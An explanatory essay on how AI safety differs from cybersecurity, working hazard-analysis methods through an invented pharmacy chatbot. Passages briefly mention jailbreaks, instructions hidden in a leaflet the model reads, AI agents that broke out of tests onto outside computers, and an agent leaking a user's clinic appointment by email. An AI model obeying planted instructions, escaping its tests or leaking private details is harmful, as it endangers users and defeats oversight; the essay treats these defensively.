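# Preventing harm by an AI system itself, beyond cybersecurity

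## What security means when the danger comes from the system

Safety engineering aims to keep a system from causing unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone attacks it. Cybersecurity protects systems and data against attack, misuse and unauthorised access. Both apply to artificial intelligence (AI), and people use "AI security" loosely for either. A supplier who calls an AI product secure may mean that outsiders cannot break into it or that it will not hurt the people around it, and a product can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

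A self-driving car might hit a pedestrian because its software failed to detect her. Perhaps the cameras worked and nobody interfered, but the software mistook a woman in a dark coat at dusk for part of the background. Or perhaps somebody tampered with the system, by corrupting the images it learned from or by breaking in remotely. Her injuries are the same either way, but the remedies have little in common. Training on more night-time images might help the software recognize pedestrians, but it would not keep an intruder out, which requires better security on the car's computers. Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with failures that involve no tampering.

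### Harm, hazard, risk and the direction of damage

Engineers settled most of the vocabulary before AI products were common. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and the probability depends on how much contact people have with the hazard, how often the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the damage. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, where "tolerable" means what society accepts in a given context, based on its current values.

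By this definition, a safe product still has hazards. Guide 51 advises against using "safe" as a label because the public is likely to misread it, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

AI has widened what counts as harm. A hiring program that rejects qualified women causes no physical injury or property damage, but it violates their fundamental rights. *Safety and security are not the same*, from the OECD (an intergovernmental economic organisation), describes a common framework for reporting AI incidents that includes such violations. For AI, then, harm means injury or damage to people, property, rights or the environment. It also helps to define a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. A car that has failed to detect a pedestrian is in a hazardous state even if she steps back onto the kerb.

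Information security classically means preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to AI. Confidentiality fails when an attacker extracts private training data or a user's conversations. Integrity fails when an attacker plants bad examples in the training data or alters an input so that the system misreads it. Availability fails when legitimate users cannot get the service.

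A quicker test is the direction of the harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), by two specialists in aircraft software and other critical systems, treats safety as concerning the harm a system may do to its environment, and security as concerning the harm the environment may do to the system. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, also defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside". The test sorts most cases, but not all. A fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot does the chatbot no damage, and AI agents that broke out of tests and intruded on outside computers were a safety failure for their developers and a security breach for the computers' owners.

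### One word for both, and a change of name

English has separate words for safety and security, but German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad*, Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost* each cover both. Qi and colleagues recount that this mattered when American officials considered sharing nuclear know-how with other countries. The officials could often share safety technology, but sharing information about security risked exposing weak points in their own installations. They had to explain the distinction to counterparts whose languages did not make it. In the essay *此安全非彼安全* (English title *Not All anquan Is the Same*), Zhao (2026) proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao*, already used for the protection of embassies and companies, for security. Zhao would not change the official names of laws and standards.

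Having separate words for "safety" and "security" does not guarantee clarity either. On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government had founded it in November 2023 to assess advanced AI models. According to that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its original remit, eWeek pointed out, had been to explore all the risks, including social harms. Critics saw a turn towards the military, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* drew attention to the British institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory.

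Kyle said in the release that the institute's work would not change. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that other programmes in the department dealt with bias, and that future risks might come not just from malicious users but "from the models themselves". In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still working on safeguards, alignment and control, and its research areas include how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how people can oversee systems that do not. The institute therefore dropped bias but kept studying the danger from AI systems themselves. The "security" in its new name mostly means national security, a third sense of the word, and anyone who reads it as cybersecurity will misjudge what the institute does.

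### The dispute over the boundary

Specialists disagree about how safety and security relate. In the OECD article, security is a subgroup of safety with the added difficulty of malicious actors. In this view, every security incident is a harm event, but many harm events have no attacker. For example, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated driver, although nobody had tried to fool the camera. Some security writers instead treat safety as part of security.

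Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two fields by intent rather than nesting one inside the other. Safety deals with accidents, and security deals with deliberate attacks. They point out that a car can be safe in normal traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, and that a medical AI can protect its data well but still be unsafe because of bias. They are uneasy with how broadly the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "safety", which it takes to include preventing AI from being "used for nefarious purposes".

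It can be hard to separate safety from security by intent. People goad chatbots into offensive replies out of boredom or curiosity, and it is not obvious that they are attackers. Much of this falls under an older category in Guide 51, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour. Such misuse is a safety matter, so a developer cannot dismiss a harm merely because the user was not following the instructions.

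Qi and colleagues probably give the most useful practical advice, which is to name both safety and security as aims, whichever field contains the other. They have good evidence that work on safety does not automatically cover security. American makers of medical devices already had to follow a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation followed in 2022. As cruder evidence, Qi and colleagues counted words in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model, in which "safety" occurs 299 times and "security" five.

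A different complaint is that "safety" now covers too much. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the way words such as "bullying" and "trauma" widen over time. They start from safety science, which has mainly dealt with serious harm to health, property and the environment. The word "safety" has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder ones, such as low mood after heavy use of a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether this is progress. The benefits they see are that developers must now specify which harms they mean, and that risk assessments cover more of AI's effects on people. The drawback they see is quarrels between factions. They also quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who thought the declaration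 from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A buyer now learns very little from the claim that a system is safe unless it comes with a list of the harms it covers.

### How the two disciplines work

Safety engineers and security engineers work differently, however their fields should be classified. A central document on the safety side is the safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Zhao compares the disciplines on most of the points below. The order of repairs on the safety side comes from ISO/IEC, and the rule for keeping a flaw secret comes from the OECD article.

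| | Safety engineering | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Faults, weak performance, design errors, unusual conditions, foreseeable misuse | Attackers, dishonest insiders, malicious software, compromised suppliers |
| First question asked | How could this system hurt someone? | What would an attacker want here, and how could they get it? |
| Methods | Hazard analysis, testing, safety cases | Threat modelling, attempted break-ins, access control, cryptography |
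| Evidence | Failure rates; coverage of the known hazards | Blocked lines of attack; coverage of the known threats |
| Repair | Redesign first, then guards, then instructions to users; retraining for a learned fault | Patch the flaw and close the access; expect the attacker to adapt |
| Disclosure of flaws | Share early, so that others avoid the same accident | Keep quiet until a patch exists, unless attackers already know |

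Safety and security habits clash most over disclosure. A carmaker that finds its cars fail to detect people in dark coats has good reason to tell the public, because pedestrians can take care and other makers can check their own cars. But if the cars also miss anyone wearing a certain printed pattern, announcing the pattern would reveal it to people who want to cause a crash. When an accident happens, investigators may not know whether it was an ordinary failure or a deliberate attack, so the OECD article calls for a clear process for turning a safety report into a security report.

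The same event can also count as serious in security and minor in safety. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a chatbot past its own restrictions. Sceptics object on safety grounds that the bomb-making advice people extract this way is too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues reply that a security engineer can call the broken restriction itself a failure, and one worth studying before models become capable enough to give advice that works.

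### Why nobody can patch a learned fault

The repair row of the table obscures the largest practical difference between AI and older software. In a conventional program, an engineer can often trace an accident to particular instructions, correct them, and work out which other functions relied on them. An engineer can't start this way with an AI model, the trained part of an AI system. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training program has adjusted until the outputs fit a body of examples. No programmer wrote a rule for recognising pedestrians. The model recognises them using many parameters that also help it recognise cyclists, prams and road signs. This is why *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out that a learning system can behave wrongly even when its code has no bugs.

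Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that the traditional way of vouching for critical software calls for near-complete understanding of how its critical components behave, which engineers consider infeasible for machine learning.

The usual repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of what it got wrong. Suppose the carmaker adds thousands of pictures of people in dark coats at dusk, which shifts the shared parameters. The car may now see the woman in the coat but also start braking for dark bollards, or become slightly worse at spotting children in daylight, because fine-tuning didn't hold its other answers fixed. Lin and colleagues warn that a safety fix can introduce new safety risks or new openings for attackers, and that training a model to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy or fairness on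 ordinary inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby write that relying on adjustments to the model as the safeguard "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse". They would add a separate component, simple enough for engineers to verify, that checks the model's behaviour while it runs.

To find out whether a repair has moved the fault elsewhere, developers need a test set, which is a collection of examples kept out of training and used only for measurement. After retraining, they have to test the model on the whole set again, including the daylight pictures that the old model handled well. They will find only the kinds of fault that the test set includes.

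### How an attack defeats a safety argument

Accidental faults are fairly stable, so an engineer with enough data can estimate how often they occur and design for the average. Qi and colleagues explain that this approach fails against an attacker, because a fault that chance triggers once in a million uses may occur every time for someone who controls the trigger.

The difference also appears in the mathematics of training. The loss *L(θ, x)* measures how wrong a model with parameters *θ* is on input *x*. Training against accidents chooses *θ* to make the average of *L(θ, x)* small over inputs from ordinary use. Training against attacks typically chooses *θ* to make the average of max *L(θ, x + δ)* small, where the maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with any alteration *δ* available to them. This second average can be large even when the first is small.

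Lin and colleagues give an example from networking. A sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver computes it again. If noise on the line has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But an intruder who changes the message can also recompute the checksum, so the receiver won't notice the change. To detect this tampering, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The checksum is still useful because most lines are noisy and few have intruders. Similarly, Qi and colleagues argue that a chatbot safeguard may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm even if a determined attacker can jailbreak it.

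Zhao shows how an attack can invalidate an entire safety case. In the case, engineers claim that a self-driving car has a safeguard for every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on the car's wireless software updates and installs a version with a different perception threshold. The engineers' test results remain correct for the software they tested, but their argument depends on the unstated premise that the car on the road is running that software. Supporting this premise requires security evidence, namely proof that the signature check works and controls on who can supply an update. Zhao fears that reviewers who see safety and security both called *anquan* will ask whether the hazard analysis was complete and never ask for that evidence.

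Engineers have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". Zhao accepts it but adds that a security problem can defeat a safety argument without being the same thing as a safety problem. Safety measures can also weaken security. Wireless updates, remote diagnosis and emergency maintenance passwords help keep a car safe, but each gives an attacker another way in. Under Guide 51's general rule, a measure against one risk should not create another intolerable risk.

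### The model, the system, and the people around them

The forged update also shows why safety is a property of the whole system rather than of the model alone. The system includes the model and everything around it in use, such as the cameras, brakes, update channel, guards, instructions and the person in the driving seat. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane, because the hazards lie in the operating environment. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes from decades of accidents in automated systems that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls it an "abstraction error" to judge the whole system from one part tested in isolation.

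Where the system's boundary lies depends on the claim someone wants to make. In *AI Safety* (2026), the system examined may be a bare model or an agent that already has its own guardrails, and the finished combination can become a component of a larger system. The danger is drawing the boundary too narrowly. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) complain that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", the opposite of what they think engineers need.

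Aviation partly supports their argument. By their account, no modern aircraft has crashed because its software failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. But engineers can check aircraft software thoroughly, while for a learned model the checking is weak as well as the requirements.

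Knowledge of the system is usually spread across more than one organisation. The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds the system and puts it on the market. The deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to its customers, as a taxi company does with cars it has bought. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the maker of a general-purpose model cannot know the settings in which others will use it, so the search for hazards falls largely to those who build it into an application. The taxi company knows that its cars will wait outside a primary school at dusk in November, but it probably knows very little about which pictures the developer trained them on.

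## Finding the ways a system could do harm

Hazard analysis is a search, before any accident, for the states a system must avoid and the ways it could enter them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry follow written procedures for this, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that the leading AI developers' safety frameworks describe no systematic method, though they mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting. A good workshop may well find the worst hazards, but nobody can check afterwards what it missed.

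### An invented pharmacy chatbot

The methods are easier to follow on one example. The pharmacy here is invented, as are all its numbers.

An online pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month about medicine doses. A language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) drafts each answer. An automatic check compares the draft with a table of dose limits, then either releases it or holds it back and refers the customer to a pharmacist. The developer built the model and the check. The pharmacy, as deployer, keeps the dose table up to date, sets the referral rules and employs the pharmacists.

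### From losses to a diagram of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, is based on the idea that accidents can happen when no component has failed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device worked as its makers intended, but the ferries' movement triggered it, and the service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control, and the analyst looks for ways control could be inadequate.

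The first step is to list the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders would find unacceptable. For the invented pharmacy, these are injury to a patient from a wrong dose, harm to a patient who goes without treatment, and exposure of private health information.

Next come the hazards, which have to be states of the system that the designers can do something about. Leveson and Thomas point out that a nuclear plant's engineers can't control the wind but can control the release of radioactive material. Likewise, the pharmacy can't control what a customer swallows, only what dose it has told the customer to take. It has three main hazards:

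- The customer has a dose from the service that is above the patient's limit.
- The customer needs a pharmacist's answer and has none when the next dose is due.
- Somebody else can read the customer's health details.

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the service must not give a customer a dose above the patient's limit". The handbook advises listing about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them, because that word hides what the analyst means. It also warns against naming a faulty part at this stage, since that narrows the search too early.

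The second step is a diagram of who controls what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. In table form, the invented pharmacy looks like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy managers | The pharmacists and the check | Staffing, referral rules, dose table | Monthly count of closed referrals; complaints |
| Pharmacist on duty | Referred conversations | Answer the customer, close the referral | The customer's messages and the held draft |
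| Automatic check | What the customer sees | Release the draft, or refer and hold | The draft; the patient's details from a form |
| Customer | What the patient takes | Give a dose, or wait | How the patient seems |

Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before the main analysis begins. Here, the managers decide how many pharmacists to employ but get no feedback about how long customers wait.

### Four ways to go wrong

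In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could cause a hazard. A command can do so in four ways, shown here for the command to refer a customer and hold the draft.

| Type of unsafe action | Example from the invented pharmacy |
|---|---|
| Not given | The check does not refer the customer when the patient is a small child |
| Wrongly given | The check sends a customer who reports an overdose to the ordinary queue, when she needs an ambulance |
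| Mistimed | The check refers the customer after the draft dose has already appeared on the screen |
| Wrong duration | The hold ends before a pharmacist has answered, or lasts beyond the time of the next dose |

Every entry includes a context, such as "when the patient is a small child". Leveson and Thomas require this because a command that was unsafe in every context would never be in the design. They also call the four types "provably complete". Even if the types are complete, analysts still have to think of the contexts themselves.

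The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might occur. These explanations are called loss scenarios. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sorts them into four classes, by whether the problem is in the controller, the feedback it receives, the path its commands take or the process it controls. Analysts first write a broad scenario for each class, then fill in the details.

### Four complete chains

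A father asks a pharmacy's AI model how much painkiller "she" can have. The child is four, but he leaves the age box on the form empty, and the program that checks the model's drafts reads an empty box as "adult". The model drafts an adult dose, which passes the check against the adult limit, and the father sees it. The unsafe action is a referral not given, the hazard is a dose above the patient's limit, and the loss is a poisoned child. The handbook warns about controllers that fill in a default value when feedback is missing. The pharmacy can now require the check to treat an empty box as "unknown" and hold the draft until somebody supplies the age.

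Suppose a model drafts "one tablet a day" for a medicine that patients take once a week. A check on the model's answers looks up the size of a single dose, finds one tablet acceptable and releases the answer. This is the kind of accident most people expect from AI, where the model gets something wrong. Retraining the model might help, but it would be quicker to require that the dose table include a weekly limit and that the check apply it.

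A customer asks an AI system for the maximum daily dose of a headache tablet, and an hour later asks the same about a cold remedy. Both answers are correct, but both products contain paracetamol, so a customer who follows both answers takes twice the daily limit. Every component worked as specified. The model drafted accurate answers, the dose table was right, and the check tested each answer on its own. Both answers would also pass a test set of single questions. The unsafe action is releasing the second answer when the first has already used up the day's allowance. The fault is in the specification, which must require the check to add up each active ingredient across a customer's recent questions.

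On a busy Saturday, the check correctly refers a customer with kidney disease, but only one pharmacist is on duty and forty people are waiting. The developer had set holds to lapse after thirty minutes so that nobody would wait indefinitely, and when this one lapses, the chatbot sends the draft. The managers had cut the evening shift because their monthly report showed every referral as closed, but the software counts lapsed referrals as closed. A lapsed hold should give the customer the number of an out-of-hours service, never the draft. The monthly report should also count lapsed referrals separately, so that the managers can see how their staffing affects referrals.

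### What threat modelling would find

Threat modelling starts from the attacker instead. For the invented pharmacy, it would probably produce a list like this:

- A thief logs in with a pharmacist's stolen password and copies health records.
- An intruder or a dishonest employee changes a limit in the dose table.
- Someone hides instructions to the model in a leaflet that it reads when drafting answers.
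- A customer poses as a doctor to get doses that the check would otherwise refer.
- Someone sends thousands of fake questions, which fill the pharmacists' queue until the holds lapse.

It would not find the two remedies, because nobody in that story is attacking anything. It can also miss harms other than physical injury. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (a model that can act through other software) that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and the agent moves a work meeting to make room, then emails colleagues the reason. This leak needs no attacker, but the paper points out that research on controlling the flow of information in agents has concentrated on attackers who plant instructions.

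STPA has the opposite weakness. An analyst who asks what happens if a limit in the dose table is wrong might think only of a typing error and overlook tampering. Leveson and Thomas suggest also asking, for each scenario, how an adversary could forge, alter, block or read the command or feedback. A variant called STPA-Sec includes this kind of analysis, and according to *SAMD* (2026) analysts have used it on self-driving cars and medical devices. Asking about adversaries would bring up the altered dose table, but not necessarily the reused password that let the intruder in, which a security specialist would know to look for.

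The two lists overlap at the lapsed hold. A flood of fake questions does the same damage there as a busy Saturday, and the same repair deals with both. Zhao describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security teams work separately but exchange findings at agreed points. In a small pharmacy, each team could simply read the other's list.

### Why older methods fit learned components poorly

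Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's parts. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes how the analyst lists what each part does, how and why it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. The weekly tablet might score 9 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, which makes 126. Clumsy wording that nobody bothers to report might score 2, 9 and 7, which also makes 126. The number is useful for sorting a long list, but it can give a possible death the same rank as a nuisance.

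A fault tree works downwards from an accident. The analyst joins its possible causes with AND and OR, then combines their probabilities. In the invented pharmacy, a wrong dose reaches the customer if the model drafts one AND the check passes it:

P(wrong dose reaches customer) = P(draft is wrong) × P(check passes it, given that it is wrong)

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is wrong, and that in a trial the check missed one in 100 deliberately planted errors. Multiplying these in the tree gives one wrong dose in 100,000 answers, or about one a month. But the planted errors may not resemble the model's own. If the model learned from an outdated leaflet and a pharmacist copied the check's dose table from the same leaflet, the check will pass the errors that the model makes. In the worst case it stops none, and 100 wrong doses a month get through.

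Figures of this kind have misled engineers. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer that expected an aircraft battery cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. They object more generally that both methods assume that parts behave the same alone as together, and that failures occur at random, as when a bearing wears out. Software doesn't wear out. It does the same thing every time the same conditions arise, so how often it fails depends on how often the conditions that make it fail arise.

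Learned components are harder to analyse with FMEA, which begins with a list of functions. Nobody can write that list for the inside of a language model. A research scientist interviewed by Rismani and colleagues said that in larger models the functions are spread through the whole and "the boundaries are not there anymore". An analyst can still treat the model as a single part with the failure mode "drafts a wrong dose", but that entry doesn't show when or why this would happen. Both methods still work well for the rest of the pharmacy's system, such as the servers, the network and the database behind the dose table.

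It is harder to say how much better STPA is than older methods. The handbook states that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. This is a summary by STPA's inventors, who cite a series of workshops on their method as the source for some of the comparisons. Mylius makes a weaker claim, and accepts that another systematic method might find much the same causes.

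### Harm without a malfunction

The car industry has a standard, ISO 21448, for the "safety of the intended functionality". As Zhao summarises it, the standard covers unreasonable risk that arises without any fault, from inadequate functions, performance limits or foreseeable misuse. The car that misses a pedestrian at dusk poses this kind of risk if its cameras and software are working as built, and so does the draft that turned a weekly tablet into a daily one.

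The standard divides the situations a vehicle may meet by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them. It is a standard for road vehicles, but the division transfers easily to the invented pharmacy:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult gives her age and asks about one medicine | A customer leaves the age box empty |
| **Unknown** | A customer asks in a dialect nobody has tried, and gets the right answer | Whatever the pharmacy has not thought of yet |

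The bottom right-hand box can't contain an example, because writing one down would make it known. The two remedies were in that box until somebody did the analysis above.

Engineers deal with known unsafe situations by changing the design or restricting its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They first have to find the unknown unsafe ones, through analysis, testing in varied conditions and trials in real traffic. Once found, these can be dealt with in the same way. STPA helps because analysts can reason from the diagram before the product has any customers. Customers' real questions also help, because people will ask things no analyst would have imagined, such as whether their dog can take the same tablets. Neither can show that no unknown unsafe situations remain.

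### What happened when people tried these methods on AI

The early evidence is about attitudes. Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. For each of FMEA and STPA, the interviewer spent about five minutes explaining the method, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and ten minutes discussing it. The interviewees liked having a structure, and several liked that STPA starts from the people affected and what they stand to lose. But they doubted that their employers would accept these methods. One product manager said such processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Another interviewee said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which STPA's second step requires. None of the 30 was a safety engineer, and they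 discussed the methods without testing them, so the interviews show what might get in the way of using these methods rather than how well they work.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) ran a fuller test in *From Silos to Systems*, applying STPA to three systems: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main steps carry over but need adapting in ways that depend on the kind of AI. The sepsis model, for example, is a simple linear formula whose warnings go to a clinician, whereas the insulin program is meant to set doses on its own. *RL-STPA* (2026) similarly argues that, for systems that learn by trial and error, the steps map clearly onto engineered components but analysts have to reinterpret them when the controller is a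 trained network. The work is also slow. For the insulin case, the lead analyst met the researchers every month for eight months.

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The analysis found technical causes of harm, such as a software bug, and organisational ones, such as staff who lacked the authority to stop the system when managers were in a hurry. Several of these could lead to harm even when each process ran as designed. To show how much work STPA takes, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Fixing these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the services' reliability rather than injuries, and John Thomas co-wrote the account of it.

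Mylius also asked for a trial on a real system, using information from its developer. The next study, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), still lacked that information, so it modelled a generic AI company from public documents and analysed it with STPA and two related methods. One looks for gaps in a written plan of who does what, and the other looks at how ordinary variation in daily work can gradually weaken a safeguard. The study found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published arrangements. Some duties had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a system. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may have assigned these duties internally, but an outsider can't confirm it.

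They also acknowledge that different analysts, given the same documents, would plausibly draw different diagrams and list different hazards. A finished table of unsafe actions therefore shows that the analysts followed the method, but not that another team would have produced the same table. The method does provide a record of the analysts' choices, which a reviewer can dispute line by line.

Doshi and colleagues turned their analysis of the calendar agent into rules that a computer can enforce. One rule bars private details from any email to a person who isn't entitled to them. The researchers wrote a formal model of the agent and had a program search every sequence of actions up to a set length. The program quickly found a leak without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. The guarantee depends on correct labels, because the rule can't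 block an email that reveals the clinic appointment unless someone has marked the appointment as private.

Mylius expects language models to take over some of the work of STPA because the method breaks it into small steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that do this. The hazards it lists include an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has doctored to steer the whole analysis. A pharmacy that bought such a tool would need a person to check its output.

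### Does a general-purpose model have too many uses to analyse?

Several of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 wondered how FMEA or STPA could work on a system with no defined use or very many uses, such as a large language model. The same model might draft dose advice, wedding speeches and tax letters, and no team could list the hazards of every use. Doshi and colleagues share much of this concern. They chose a calendar agent because a general-purpose agent has such a wide scope that it is difficult to say precisely what it must never do.

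The usual reply, which Zhao takes from Bloomfield and Rushby, is to analyse the deployed system rather than the model. The invented pharmacy example supports this. Its analysis had to establish only that the language model drafts text, that the text may be wrong, and that the check can release or hold it, so it did not need an inventory of what the model can do. The losses, commands and people were few enough to fit in short tables.

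The reply works less well when the deployed system is general-purpose. A parent can ask such an assistant the question about the four-year-old, and it may have no dose table, check or pharmacist behind it. Its developer can still start from the losses. A dose above the patient's limit is a hazard wherever it appears, and Mylius notes that analysts can confine an STPA to the losses that matter most. The objection does mean that the developer can't claim to have covered every context in which someone might ask, but it doesn't justify skipping the analysis.

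A deployer therefore also has to keep its system as narrow as the one it analysed. The tables above no longer describe the pharmacy's chatbot if it will also interpret a blood test when a customer asks, or if the pharmacy later connects it to software that orders repeat prescriptions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how developers build such systems, lists as an open problem how they should set, approve and revise safety requirements, and whether those requirements cover everyone affected and all the tools that interact.

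## Setting an acceptable risk and adding safeguards

Hazard analysis lists ways a system could do harm. No developer can rule out all of them, so somebody has to decide how often a harm may happen before the system is unfit for use. The invented pharmacy allows at most one answer in 100,000 to give a dangerous dose, which is one a month at 100,000 questions a month. It could have set a limit by weighing costs, by comparing the chatbot with what it replaces, or by taking a number from a standard. These methods produce surprisingly different results.

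### As low as reasonably practicable

British workplace law mostly avoids fixed numbers. It tells employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, takes its definition from a 1949 court judgment. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may omit a safeguard only if that sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk. For example, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five people bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

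Suppose the pharmacy could buy a second check for £100,000 a year that would stop nearly every remaining dangerous answer, and that one dangerous answer in 200 kills somebody. Twelve such answers a year cause 0.06 deaths on average. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) put the value of preventing one death at about £1 million, so the second check is worth about £60,000 a year. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because £100,000 is not grossly more than £60,000, and the £60,000 leaves out the benefit of preventing poisonings that people survive. HSE gives no formula for gross disproportion, but the larger the risk, the further the cost can exceed the benefit before HSE considers it grossly disproportionate.

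ALARP assumes that somebody can estimate both the risk and the cost. Inspectors usually avoid this calculation by asking whether the employer follows recognised good practice. A new technology may have no established good practice, in which case the employer has to argue from first principles. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the 2001 framework.

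### No worse than before

A developer can instead promise that the system will be no worse than the person or machine it replaces. Suppose the pharmacy's pharmacists used to answer 10,000 phone calls a month and gave dangerous advice once in 20,000 calls. A chatbot that just meets its limit is five times safer per answer, but it gives twice as many dangerous answers, one a month instead of one every two months, because it handles ten times as many questions. Whether patients are better off depends on what the other 90,000 people did before. If they guessed, the chatbot has probably prevented harm, but if they read the leaflet correctly, it may have added some.

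This method assumes that somebody measured the old error rate and that it was acceptable. It also treats human and model errors as interchangeable. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose may correct herself by the next call, while a model can repeat one mistake to everybody who asks the same question.

### Fixed numerical bands

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers estimate the risk without the safeguard, then choose a level that would reduce it to a tolerable risk. The third column converts the highest rate in each band into years.

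| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use | Highest rate, as one failure in about | Chance of failing when called on, if needed once a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

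The pharmacy's check is in frequent use because the model drafts about 100 wrong doses a month. One dangerous answer a month is roughly 1.4 × 10⁻³ an hour, or 140 times the maximum rate SIL 1 allows.

HSE's own figures lead to almost the opposite conclusion. HSE limits each person's risk of death to one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. It regards a risk below about one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. If the pharmacy's 0.06 deaths a year are spread across 50,000 patients, each patient's average yearly risk is about one in 830,000, only slightly above that level.

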